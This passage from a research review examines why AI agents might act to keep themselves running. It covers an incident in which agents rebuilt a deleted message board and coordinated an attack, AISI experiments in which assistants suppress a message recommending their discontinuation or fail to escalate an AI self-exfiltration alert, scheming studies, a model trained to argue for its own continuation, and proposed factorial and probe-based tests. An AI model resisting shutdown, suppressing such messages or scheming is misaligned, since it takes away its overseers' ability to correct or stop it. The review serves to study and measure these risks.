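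The incident partly supports each side of the dispute over assembled systems. The agents kept pursuing the narrow aim they started with, a passing score, which fits Drexler's claim that narrow goals needn't grow into broad ones. However, their methods did not stay narrow. The incident also isn't a fair test of Drexler's proposal, because OpenAI was running capable general agents with long budgets rather than bounded services. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", the sort of system Gwern expects developers to want.

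The evidence for Hammond and colleagues' idea is strong on capabilities but weak on goals. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some experiments needed one agent to end its run while others watched the result. But the members already shared the group's main aim. The clearest candidate for a new goal is helping the "collective", which some agents put ahead of their own tasks. Even this may have come from training, since one researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Whether that training explains the behaviour was outside the scope of the investigation.

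These conclusions depend on about 1,300 very long transcripts, which the investigators had to analyse in six days with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of that model had taken part in the incident. The investigators found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so it may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

It also matters which part of the system carried the behaviour forward. Agents had used an earlier message board in June, and according to OpenAI, a fresh installation of the software store erased it on 6 July. Two days later, new agents had built another. Their tendency to do so can't have come from the erased messages, so it probably came from the models or the agents' situation. On 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time, and activity fell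 sharply. Yet a later group found the surviving board and adopted its predecessors' method for proving who had written a message. If an operator stops every agent but keeps the store, the next group can find those methods. Even if the operator erases the store, the models may build a new board.

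## Which additions matter most

The agents that rebuilt their message board may have done so because of their training, their impossible tasks or their long budgets. All three were present at once, so one incident isn't enough to separate their effects. Researchers could do so by varying the conditions independently and counting how often the behaviour follows.

### Twelve factors, varied independently

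In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) report such an experiment, run at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. They built 11 scenarios in which a language model could do something people would disapprove of, which they call unsanctioned behaviour. In one, an assistant picks out the Slack messages that a chief executive should see, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. Suppressing that message counts as unsanctioned. In another, a model reviews security alerts and may fail to escalate a report that an AI has copied itself out of its owner's systems.

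The researchers varied 12 factors. Six of them, which they call strategic, change what the model stands to gain:

- whether it has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether it faces replacement or restriction
- whether somebody will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
- whether its written reasoning is private

The other six are instructions to avoid misaligned actions, instructions about independence, advice on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label on the model's reasoning. A program chose each setting at random, so runs with and without a stated goal had, on average, the same mix of other settings. The study covered 23 models and 628,653 runs, and another language model judged whether each run contained the behaviour.

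Järviniemi and colleagues measured effects in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Their method, logistic regression, fits the equation

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=e^{b}\times e^{c_1(F_1)}\times\dots\times e^{c_{12}(F_{12})}.$$

Here $P$ is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, $b$ sets the starting level for a given model and scenario, and $c_i(F_i)$ is the fitted effect of factor $i$ at its current setting. Each factor multiplies the odds. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a rate of 1% to about 1.5%, a rate of 10% to about 14%, and a rate of 50% to 60%. Measuring effects in percentage points would treat a rise from 1% to 5% the same as a rise from 50% to 54%, although the first makes the behaviour five times as common and the second makes it barely more common.

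### Goals, instructions and threats

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, reports that a stated goal and a goal conflict each changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. The goals were broad missions, such as achieving concrete business results and being wary of anything that could harm the company. In 92% of the model and scenario combinations where either factor had a clear effect, it increased the behaviour.

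Instructions in the prompt mattered about as much. Models behaved better when told not to do things people would disapprove of, and worse when encouraged to solve problems without consulting anyone.

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers fitted the regression with each group alone and with both together. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 points, the other factors alone by 50, and all twelve by 100. The strategic factors then add 60 points to an empty regression and 50 to one that already contains the others. The average is 55 of the 100 points, so their share is 55%. The actual share was slightly over half, and for most models it was between 30% and 70%. UK AISI calls the split somewhat arbitrary, because a different choice of factors could have changed it.

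The threat factor is the one most directly related to persistence. Some runs included documents about decommissioning the model and deleting its data. Others included a milder threat or a threat to a different AI, and the rest included no threat. Threats tended to increase unsanctioned behaviour, but less consistently than goals and goal conflicts did.

In two further versions of the Slack scenario, the unwelcome message recommends cancelling improvements to the AI or cancelling its wider rollout. Across all models, assistants suppressed the message about discontinuation in 5.6% of runs, the one about improvements in 5.1%, and the one about the rollout in 5.0%. These raw figures are rough because the researchers ran some models more often than others. Still, assistants suppressed the message that threatened their existence only slightly more often than the other two. A general tendency to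 favour AI projects would explain this at least as well as a tendency to survive.

Another result fits poorly with the theory of instrumental persistence. An agent that acts to change an outcome should act mainly when it can succeed, but whether the unsanctioned action would work had only a small effect on how often models took it. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models respond more to the striking parts of a story than to the consequences of their actions. They add that the models may have missed the clues, which were often subtle, such as a calendar entry showing that two people would meet later that day anyway.

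Much of the more capable models' apparently greater sensitivity to goal conflict came from a single scenario, in which a manager asks for an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The model often asks him for clarification instead of sending it, which could well be good judgement. When the researchers excluded four ambiguous scenarios, including this one, the effects of stated goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models. The factor of 1.5 is therefore least certain for the models that companies are most likely to use now.

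### Scenarios built to go wrong

The researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in their first versions of the scenarios. They revised the scenarios until some appeared, in some cases trying around a dozen modifications. This risks circular analysis, in which researchers select a scenario because it produces a behaviour and then use it to explain that behaviour.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, regardless of the wording or whether anyone threatens it. A researcher writes 30 versions of a scenario with a shutdown threat and runs each 20 times. There is an 84% chance that at least one version produces misbehaviour in two or more of its 20 runs. If the researcher then deletes the threat from that version and runs it again, they will probably see no misbehaviour, and the threat will look like the cause even though it had no effect.

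More runs would expose this kind of luck. They wouldn't help if the researcher had adjusted the wording until it worked with the threat in place, because almost any later change could then spoil the effect.

Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against this by testing revisions on random combinations of the factors and on randomly chosen models. A revision therefore had to raise the average rate across runs with and without a threat. But where the threat factor varied, half the runs included a threat of replacement and only a quarter had no threat, so the revisions may still have suited the versions with a threat better. The researchers do not consider this a major limitation.

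Their precautions make the comparisons more trustworthy, but the rates still come from scenarios that people adjusted to produce bad behaviour. GPT-5's overall rate is 9%, but all 678 of its cases come from one of the eleven scenarios. In that scenario, the model had to flag an incorrect automated decision while compiling a review, and the researchers note that confusion about the task could explain some of the cases. An office manager therefore can't infer that GPT-5 would act against her wishes in 9% of its work. Suspicion of being tested also appeared in some models' transcripts, including 30% of the Claude Opus 4.5 transcripts that the researchers checked.

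*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that an explicit long-term goal was the strongest driver of scheming, the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal, across 400 scenarios. But the study kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed when its prompt included a long-term goal. Removing the goal afterwards comes close to the circular comparison above, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The models tested, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old by now. Some of the assigned goals were about self-preservation, so the result concerns what agents do with such a goal once someone gives it to them.

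The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws its verdict on self-preservation from only two studies and rates their evidence "consistent weak positive". Both studies relied on highly salient conditions, such as an imminent shutdown, so their results could reflect instrumental self-preservation or a simpler reaction to how the researchers set up the scenario. Neither tested for subtler forms of self-preservation, such as acquiring resources well in advance.

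### Switching the modules on and off

These studies vary goals, instructions and circumstances, but not the memory, planners or restart machinery that engineers add. Testing those features takes an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component and compares the results. Researchers published many ablations of agents in 2026, but most measured how well the agents did their tasks. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that researchers often treat tools, too, as a neutral extension of what a model can do.

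In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave each component a standard interface so that they could swap one without rebuilding the rest. In one test, GPT-5 mini controlled a simulated delivery courier with deadlines and limited supplies, and was scored on hourly profit. Replacing a basic memory with one that stores raw records, summaries and general lessons raised the profit from 8.54 to 30.67 when the agent alternated between reasoning and acting, and from 6.18 to 26.78 when it planned before acting. With plain step-by-step reasoning, better memory helped less, and less consistently. These are averages of only three runs, but the differences are large and indicate that the value of a memory depends on the reasoning method used with it.

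*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. On a question-answering benchmark, a small Llama model scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. Adding up the five separate effects explained 92% of the differences between combinations, and including interactions between pairs made the predictions worse.

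That seems to contradict *AgentSpec*, but differences between the tasks could explain it. In Liu's test, the average score was 0.204 with tools and 0.043 without, so tools alone probably account for most of the variation. The agent also had at most four steps per question, which left little time for a memory or a plan to be useful. The courier worked over a much longer task, so it is the better comparison for an assistant that runs for months.

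A few ablations come closer to testing persistence. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) tests an agent that stores intentions for later and normally retires a one-off intention once it has acted on it. Without that step, both models tested gave more false alarms, because old intentions kept triggering help that nobody needed. The refund loop at the kitchen importer worked the same way. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes an ablation of a recovery system that removes one step at a time from restoring the agent's files, restoring its context and summarising the failed attempt. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) includes a condition with no memory, but it examines whether stored preferences distort answers or leak into unrelated subjects.

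None of these ablations measures persistence-favouring actions. Somebody may have run that experiment, but these results can't stand in for it.

The AISI data don't fill this gap either, because Järviniemi and colleagues barely tested interactions between factors. They checked only whether an action's effectiveness mattered more when the model had a goal, had no oversight or received certain reasoning instructions, and they found no significant difference. They assume in their main equation that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the others, so removing one doesn't change the effects of the rest. In the backup-server calculation, by contrast, removing any one part reduced the gain to zero.

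### Is it the model or the scaffold?

The AISI counts show very large differences between models. In the Slack scenario with the message about discontinuation, Claude Opus 4.1 suppressed the message in 22% of 1,717 runs. Claude Opus 4.5 never did so in 326 runs, nor did GPT-5.2 in 978. GPT-5.2's true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, but even then its odds of suppressing the message would be more than ninety times lower than those of Opus 4.1. By comparison, a stated goal changes the odds by a factor of about 1.5. Suspicion of a test doesn't obviously explain the difference between models, since Opus 4.5 voiced it in only 2% of its runs in this scenario. However, the scenario may have suited some models better than others.

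Training alone can produce a model that argues for its own continuation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes further training on single questions and answers in which the model treats its continued operation as worth preserving. In later conversations about shutdown or replacement, the trained model pointed to lost context and unfinished work, although its training had not included the long sessions in which an assistant accumulates context. In one example that a judge scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, it argued its case but neither refused nor deceived anybody. The researchers trained this behaviour deliberately, so the experiment shows that it can come from the model but does not show how often it does.

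The same scaffold can make one model do much worse and another much better, so averaging over models can hide its influence. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, calling them directly and through three kinds of scaffold. The kind of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. But individual models changed far more with one scaffold, which splits each question into parts for several copies of the model. On a benchmark for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 percentage points worse with this scaffold and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. Some of this may come from a change in the question, because splitting it usually removed the multiple-choice options.

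Those benchmarks consist of separate questions, so they don't capture effects that build up over weeks. Memory probably matters more over such periods. Du reports that success on linked tasks across several sessions fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when an active memory was replaced with only a long context window, and argues that having a memory often matters more than which model the agent uses. It seems that safety can also change while the model stays fixed, since the bug-fixing agent refused far fewer malicious requests after reading its own strategies.

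The effect of a memory also depends on the model that reads it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) reports that the effects of a self-updated memory varied across models and benchmarks. In Chen and colleagues' delivery task, a small model trained by reinforcement learning earned 5.80 an hour with a basic scaffold but 4.03 with a richer memory and more explicit reasoning. A version trained with regular summaries of its own history earned 7.07 with the same additions.

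An agent's tendency to resist being stopped or to hide an unwelcome message therefore seems to come mostly from the model. The scaffold determines how often the agent can act on that tendency and what actions are available to it, and the agent's own notes may alter the tendency over many sessions. Switching models is therefore likely to change the effects of every addition. Gringras concludes that safety requires testing each configuration.

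### Ranking the additions

The table ranks seven additions by how likely each is to make an agent take persistence-favouring actions. "Moderate" means unsanctioned behaviour changed when controlled experiments on several models varied the feature. "Weak" means the evidence comes from a few cases or from other kinds of behaviour, and "argument" means the only support is reasoning. No addition has strong evidence, because no experiment covered here both varied an addition and measured persistence.

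| Rank | Addition | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing objective | Raised the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by about 1.5 at AISI; strongest driver in *SchemeArena* | Moderate |
| 2 | Instruction to act independently | Among the largest effects at AISI | Moderate |
| 3 | Long horizon | An agent with a large budget hesitated to end its run in the Hugging Face attack | Weak |
| 4 | Memory the agent can rewrite | Accumulated notes caused more violations on identical inputs | Weak |
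| 5 | Actions that affect its own lifecycle | Necessary for resistance, but nobody compared agents with and without them | Argument |
| 6 | Resource signals | Low readings made some agents stop early | Weak, mixed direction |
| 7 | Automatic restart | In the calculation, it removed most of the reason to pay for survival | Argument |

A standing objective ranks first because it has the best evidence and because, without one, the other additions give an assistant no instrumental reason to persist. The order from third to fifth place is a judgement that one good experiment could change. Resource signals rank low because their effect depends heavily on how they are presented. Context anxiety shortened runs, while in the Sugarscape study one sentence calling the world a game may have changed how often one model attacked its neighbour.

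Removing actions that affect the agent's own lifecycle is probably the most reliable way for a developer to reduce the risk, even though these actions rank fifth in the table as a cause. An assistant that can't rent servers, change its timer or edit the supervisor's settings can do little about being stopped, whatever its disposition. Automatic restart would rank first instead of last if the only question were whether the deployed system keeps running.

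The top two entries are also the easiest to change, because both are usually sentences in a prompt. The office manager can replace "keep our deliveries on track" with a list of this week's deliveries, and "solve problems on your own" with "ask me if you are unsure", without removing any feature the developer added.

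## How to detect the shift

The missing experiment would switch the operations assistant's features on and off and count how often it takes an action that favours its own persistence. A higher count would still be hard to interpret, because a billing rule, a habit or a goal can all lead to the same purchase. Several formal measures of goal-directedness help with this, but none is specific to persistence.

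### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues compare two explanations of the same series of actions. A "device" reacts to its surroundings by a fixed table, whereas an "agent" has an aim and usually takes the best step towards it. Each explanation gives the observed actions some probability. If an observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d},$$

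where $M_g$ is the probability of the actions averaged over many possible agents, and $M_d$ is the same average over devices.

They tried this in a grid containing four coloured balloons. They modelled devices as choosing each move from the previous move and the kind of cell ahead, and agents as heading for a balloon with occasional mistakes. A system that went straight to the magenta balloon was classified as an agent, at odds of about 940 to 1. One that followed the walls was classified as a device, because "turn right at a wall" predicted its path better than assuming it was heading for any of the balloons. Another took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away and was still classified as an agent, so the method doesn't require perfect competence.

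The result depends on which explanations the observer compares. One system headed for one balloon, then switched to another. Models of it as a device predicted its path better than models of it as an agent with one fixed goal, but models of it as an agent that could change goals predicted the path far better than either.

For the operations assistant, an observer could compare an agent that pursues the written assignment with one that steers towards continuing to run. The mechanisms considered should include the scaffold's timer and billing rule, and the simple habit of repeating earlier actions.

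### Changing what an action leads to

This comparison considers only what a system actually does. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe and so reduce the flow ideally, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

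Their example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. The mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way in the remaining 25%. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70,$$

compared with 0.30 if it heads left. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this, it will head left. It will also respond to changes in the ice. If it starts slipping three times out of four, it should aim left in order to land on the right.

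The same set-up can show whether the mouse values a position for its own sake. Suppose the cheese now arrives with the same probability wherever the mouse stands. A mouse that wants only cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, because its position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese. If it wants to be in the right-hand square regardless of the cheese, it will keep adjusting.

The same test can be run with survival in place of the square. Researchers could tell the assistant that another system will finish the invoices whatever happens, and then vary whether renting a server would keep the assistant running. If the assistant still rents the server mainly when this improves its chances of survival, it values survival for its own sake or for some purpose the researchers have overlooked.

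The proof that this method correctly identifies an agent's aims assumes that the agent always does what is best by its own standard and knows about each change. A language model may misinterpret what the researchers tell it or treat it as false. Kenton and colleagues also point out that a system's apparent purpose can come from its maker. If somebody replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on in a cold room, but a designer who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently. The same may be true of assistants that persist because customers kept choosing them.

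### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming a particular goal than by guessing at random. For step-by-step decision problems such as grid worlds, it can be written as

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi_\beta(D\mid \mathbf{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

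Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour and $U$ is the goal being considered. The sum covers every decision $D$, where $\mathbf{Pa}_D$ is the information available at that decision and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The prediction $\pi_\beta$ describes a system that pursues $U$ with competence $\beta$ but is otherwise as random as possible. Choosing the best $\beta$ means a clumsy system can still score above zero.

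Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, for an average log score of $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2=-0.50$. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 scores $\ln0.5=-0.69$. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, and one that moved at random would have an MEG of zero.

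A mouse that moved away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because avoiding something is as predictable as pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark worse-than-chance behaviour. Without it, an assistant that always shut itself down early would get the same score for trying to keep running as one that never stopped.

An overall score can also hide the behaviour of interest. Suppose the assistant decides 200 times whether to extend its server lease, and its task requires an extension in 100 of those cases. It extends in 95 of those 100 and in 40 of the 100 where it shouldn't. The goal of completing its task correctly predicts 155 of the 200 choices, for a MEG of 0.16 per decision. The goal of continuing to run predicts 135, for a MEG of 0.06. The task explains the choices better overall, even though the assistant needlessly prolonged its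 run in 40% of the cases where it should have stopped. Researchers should therefore report those cases separately.

A high score for survival can also be misleading. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a target only through an intermediate step, the system will appear at least as directed at the step as at the target. The assistant's decision about whether to have maintenance postponed affects Friday's payment only through whether the assistant is running on Friday. For that decision, survival will therefore score at least as high as the payment, even if the payment is the assistant's only goal.

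The score depends heavily on which outcomes an observer considers, and it is uninformative if these are just the system's own actions. Computing it also requires running alternative policies in the same environment. MacDermott and colleagues tested it only in a small grid world.

### What a system could do if it tried

A system might rarely prolong its run because it doesn't try, or because it doesn't know how. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

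$$\text{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi^*_c}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

$R_\pi$ is the model's actual result, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the result of random choices, and $R_{\pi^*_c}$ is the best result possible with the model's abilities. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities.

In one test, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring the blocks with an inaccurate ruler. The researchers first had each model estimate the height of one block as its only task. They used the errors to simulate how tall a tower the model could have built with the same care. Most of the eight models they tested in early 2025 did worse than they could have, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably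 measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a property of the model. In a test, encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results but left them far below what it could have achieved. Everitt and colleagues used models without a scaffold and measured only how hard they pursued goals stated in the prompt, so the scores don't measure how strongly an agent pursues goals that nobody gave it.

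The same formula could measure persistence. Suppose an assistant whose task is over survives 36% of simulated outages, compared with 30% for random choices. When researchers tell it to keep itself running, it survives 90%. Its score is $(36-30)/(90-30)=0.1$, so it uses little of its ability to survive when nobody asks it to. Another assistant might also survive 36% of outages but do no better when told to try. It would score 1, so a more capable successor might survive many more outages without being asked to.

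### A factorial test of the operations assistant

Testing the effect of the features requires a situation in which continuing to run would harm the task. Suppose the assistant's written assignment ends on Thursday, and the last item is to spend the final $100 of the budget on faster shipping for a late order. The assistant's server lease expires on Friday, and it could spend the $100 on extending the lease instead. The order would then arrive two days later, and the assistant would keep running after its work was done.

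Some runs should include an option to extend the lease on a server the assistant doesn't use. If it extends that lease as often as the lease on a server it does use, it may simply have a habit of renewing leases or have misunderstood the assignment.

Four features can each be on or off in a run: memory across sessions, a planner, a budget tracker and automatic restart. This gives $2^4=16$ configurations. The model and the assignment stay the same throughout, and the payment account and the option to extend the lease stay available, because the assistant couldn't pay for an extension without them. When memory is off, irrelevant notes of the same length take its place, so that a difference can't come merely from having more text in the context window. The earlier calculation predicts that automatic restart will reduce the assistant's reason to pay for the lease and that the other three features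 will increase it.

Rare actions require many runs. Suppose a feature raises the rate from 1% to 2%. If researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, the number of runs they need with the feature, and again without it, is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.01\times0.99+0.02\times0.98)}{(0.02-0.01)^2}\approx2{,}300.$$

A factorial test uses every run to test all four features. Each feature is on in eight of the 16 configurations, so about 290 runs per configuration, or 4,640 in total, provide roughly 2,300 runs with each feature and 2,300 without it. Adding the features one at a time to a basic assistant would require five groups of 2,300, or 11,500 runs.

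The 290 runs should use more than one scenario, since a single scenario produced all of GPT-5's unsanctioned behaviour in *Propensity Inference*. Researchers could write 29 scenarios and run each ten times per configuration to see whether a result depends on just one scenario.

### What adding one feature can miss

Suppose the true rate is 5% in configurations that combine memory, the planner and the budget tracker, and 1% in all others. Automatic restart makes no difference in this example.

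| Configuration | Rate |
|---|---|
| Basic assistant | 1% |
| Basic assistant plus any one feature | 1% |
| All four features | 5% |
| All four features except memory | 1% |
| All four features except the planner | 1% |
| All four features except the budget tracker | 1% |

A developer who adds one feature at a time to the basic assistant will find no effect, however many runs she makes. Removing memory from the full system reduces the rate from 5% to 1%, and she can detect that drop with about 280 runs of each version.

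Removing a feature from the full system can also mislead. If memory and the planner could each raise the rate on its own, removing one would change nothing because the other would still be there, but adding either to the basic assistant would reveal the effect. Researchers who don't know in advance how the features work together need both kinds of comparison, and a factorial test includes them.

Averages from a factorial test can also mislead. In the example, two of the eight configurations with memory have the 5% rate, so the average with memory is $(6\times1\%+2\times5\%)/8=2\%$, compared with 1% without it. Memory doubles the rate on average, even though it has no effect by itself.

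To find the combined effect, researchers have to test for an interaction, meaning how much one feature's effect depends on another. Detecting a small interaction takes far more runs than detecting a small average effect. If the rate is 2% when two features are both on and 1% otherwise, detecting their interaction takes about 970 runs per configuration. If the rise to 2% requires three features, detecting the three-way interaction takes about 3,500 runs per configuration. The effect in the table is much larger, so about 290 would be enough.

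Researchers also have to decide in advance how to measure an interaction. Suppose memory alone raises the rate from 1% to 2%, the planner alone does the same, and both together raise it to 4%. The joint increase is three percentage points, which is more than the two points from adding the separate increases. But the planner doubles the rate with or without memory, so an analysis that multiplies odds, like the one in *Propensity Inference*, would find almost no interaction.

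With four features there are 15 effects to test, from four main effects to one four-way interaction. If none of them is real and the tests are independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Researchers should therefore name the few effects they care about beforehand and repeat any surprising result with new runs.

### Testing as the notes accumulate

An assistant that passes a test on its first day may behave differently after a month of taking notes. Researchers could have it work through several simulated weeks and test a separate copy of the assistant with the memory saved from each week, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did for other violations. The original assistant shouldn't take the tests, because notes about them would affect its later behaviour. If the provider may update the model during the study, a copy with an empty memory should also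 take the test each time.

Thousands of runs from one saved memory still sample only one history. Suppose one assistant in five develops a habit of extending its lease, depending on which jobs it gets first. A study that follows a single assistant has an 80% chance of missing the habit. If ten assistants build up their memories separately, the chance that none develops it falls to $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

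If the rate rises, researchers can look for the cause in the notes. They could delete every note about servers and backups from one copy, delete the same number of unrelated notes from another, and test both again. If the rate fell only in the first copy, that would suggest the deleted notes about servers and backups had maintained the behaviour.

### Separating the three kinds of persistence

Further tests can help to establish why an assistant persists. The table gives the results that each kind of persistence predicts.

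| Change | Mechanical persistence | Instrumental persistence | Terminal persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the model with one that writes gibberish | The system still restarts | Efforts to continue stop | Efforts to continue stop |
| Let another system finish the task | No change | Efforts to continue fade | Efforts to continue remain |
| Make the task go better if the assistant stops | No change | The assistant stops | The assistant tries to continue |
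| Block the usual way of staying on | The same step repeats | The assistant looks for another way | The assistant looks for another way |

The flexibility test, which retry loops mostly failed, blocks a system's usual way of staying on to see whether it finds another. Passing can suggest that more than restart machinery is at work, but we would expect the same result from either kind of goal. Changing what the task requires distinguishes the two better.

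Researchers could also vary the cost of the lease extension from one dollar to 100 and measure how much harm to the task the assistant accepts. An assistant that extends its lease only when this barely harms the task may be careless or mildly biased. If it repeatedly gives up important work to extend the lease after its own tasks are over, the case for terminal persistence is stronger.

The table assumes that the assistant understands and believes the change. If it doubts that another system will finish the invoices, it may keep running for the sake of the task and appear to value survival itself. Researchers can clear the context window first to rule out mere repetition of earlier actions. A system that valued its survival could also stop when asked, because it expected that resisting would get it removed. Researchers would need evidence from inside the model to rule this out.

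### Maps and plans inside a model

Each layer of a language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recover information from these activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, as it found its way to a goal square in grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares.

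The first probe had to identify the contents of each square from the activations. It was right about 70% of the time, and it located the agent and the goal to within two steps on average, even on the largest grids. It was least reliable at identifying walls. On 11-by-11 grids, a simpler, linear probe was only 39.1% accurate, compared with 75.7% for the first probe.

The researchers used the decoded map to check whether the model's bad moves made sense given how it seemed to represent the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were correct on the map. A model can therefore look less goal-directed than it is because its representation of the grid is inaccurate. However, there are only four possible moves, and often more than one is good, so some of this agreement could be chance. Comparing the moves with maps decoded from other grids would show how much. Across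 all moves, 82.5% were correct on the decoded map and about 87% in the real grid, so the map predicted the model's moves slightly worse than the grid did.

Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves. After the model finished its written reasoning, the probe identified the next move 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Using activations recorded before the reasoning, it identified five moves in a row 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance. The model therefore seems to hold some information about later steps. But random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, because a path through a grid often continues in the same direction for several squares.

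A model may not use information that can be read from its activations. Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model did by replacing some activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the places where the probes had read the map, did not change the model's choice. The choice changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at the text describing the grid or immediately before the answer.

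The model also tended to move towards objects that looked like goals. When a key appeared in a maze with no door to unlock, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. The researchers suggest that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. An assistant could similarly react to a "backup" button because such buttons usually matter, without wanting to survive.

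A probe for persistence would also leave open whether what it detects causes the model's behaviour. If a model has just read a shutdown notice, a probe will very likely find the shutdown in its activations, as it would any other news the model had read. More useful evidence would be an internal estimate of the assistant's chance of survival, if altering that estimate changed the assistant's choices even after the task no longer depended on survival. Arghal and colleagues' study provides no evidence this specific about the goals of a real assistant, and it used one fairly small model in a game where everything was visible.

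### An entropy score for survival

Altman proposes the Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol to tell terminal from instrumental persistence. The protocol records an agent's path through a small grid, including its position, actions and rewards. It feeds this record to a quantum Boltzmann machine, a statistical model that runs on an ordinary computer but uses mathematics from quantum physics. The model has eight hidden units, internal variables whose state depends on the record. The main score is the entropy, or uncertainty, of four of them. Altman expects that a terminal wish to survive will link the two halves of the hidden units more strongly than an instrumental one, which would raise this entropy.

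The protocol perfectly separated the two kinds of agent in a 10-by-10 grid, with 30 paths from each. Average entropy was 0.381 higher for the agents designed to value survival. A later run with nominally the same settings gave a gap of 0.577, so the size of the difference isn't very stable. In another experiment, Altman varied how much weight an agent gave to survival, and average entropy generally rose with that weight.

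The protocol did much worse outside this setting. In a one-dimensional corridor, the gap was −0.035, meaning the survival-seeking agents scored slightly lower. In a separate test of grid size, the gap fell from 0.863 on a 10-by-10 grid to 0.0025 on a 50-by-50 grid. Agents built to mimic survival-seeking produced false positives at rates of 0.40 to 0.75, above the protocol's limit of 0.25. Altman accepts that these failures rule out using the protocol on deployed systems.

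The published equations have a more basic problem. They define the energy of the hidden units, for a given set of observed features $v$, as

$$H(v)=-\sum_j a_j(v)\,h_j-\Gamma\sum_j\sigma^x_j.$$

Here $h_j$ is the state of hidden unit $j$, and $a_j(v)$ is how strongly the observed features push that unit. The second sum lets each unit mix its two possible states, and $\Gamma$ sets the strength of the mixing. Every term involves only one hidden unit, so the equation has no term, such as $h_jh_k$, that would link two of them.

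Without such a term, the hidden units are independent once the features are fixed. Their joint state is therefore a product of eight separate states, $\rho_1\otimes\dots\otimes\rho_8$, and the entropy of the first half is simply

$$S_A(v)=S(\rho_1)+S(\rho_2)+S(\rho_3)+S(\rho_4).$$

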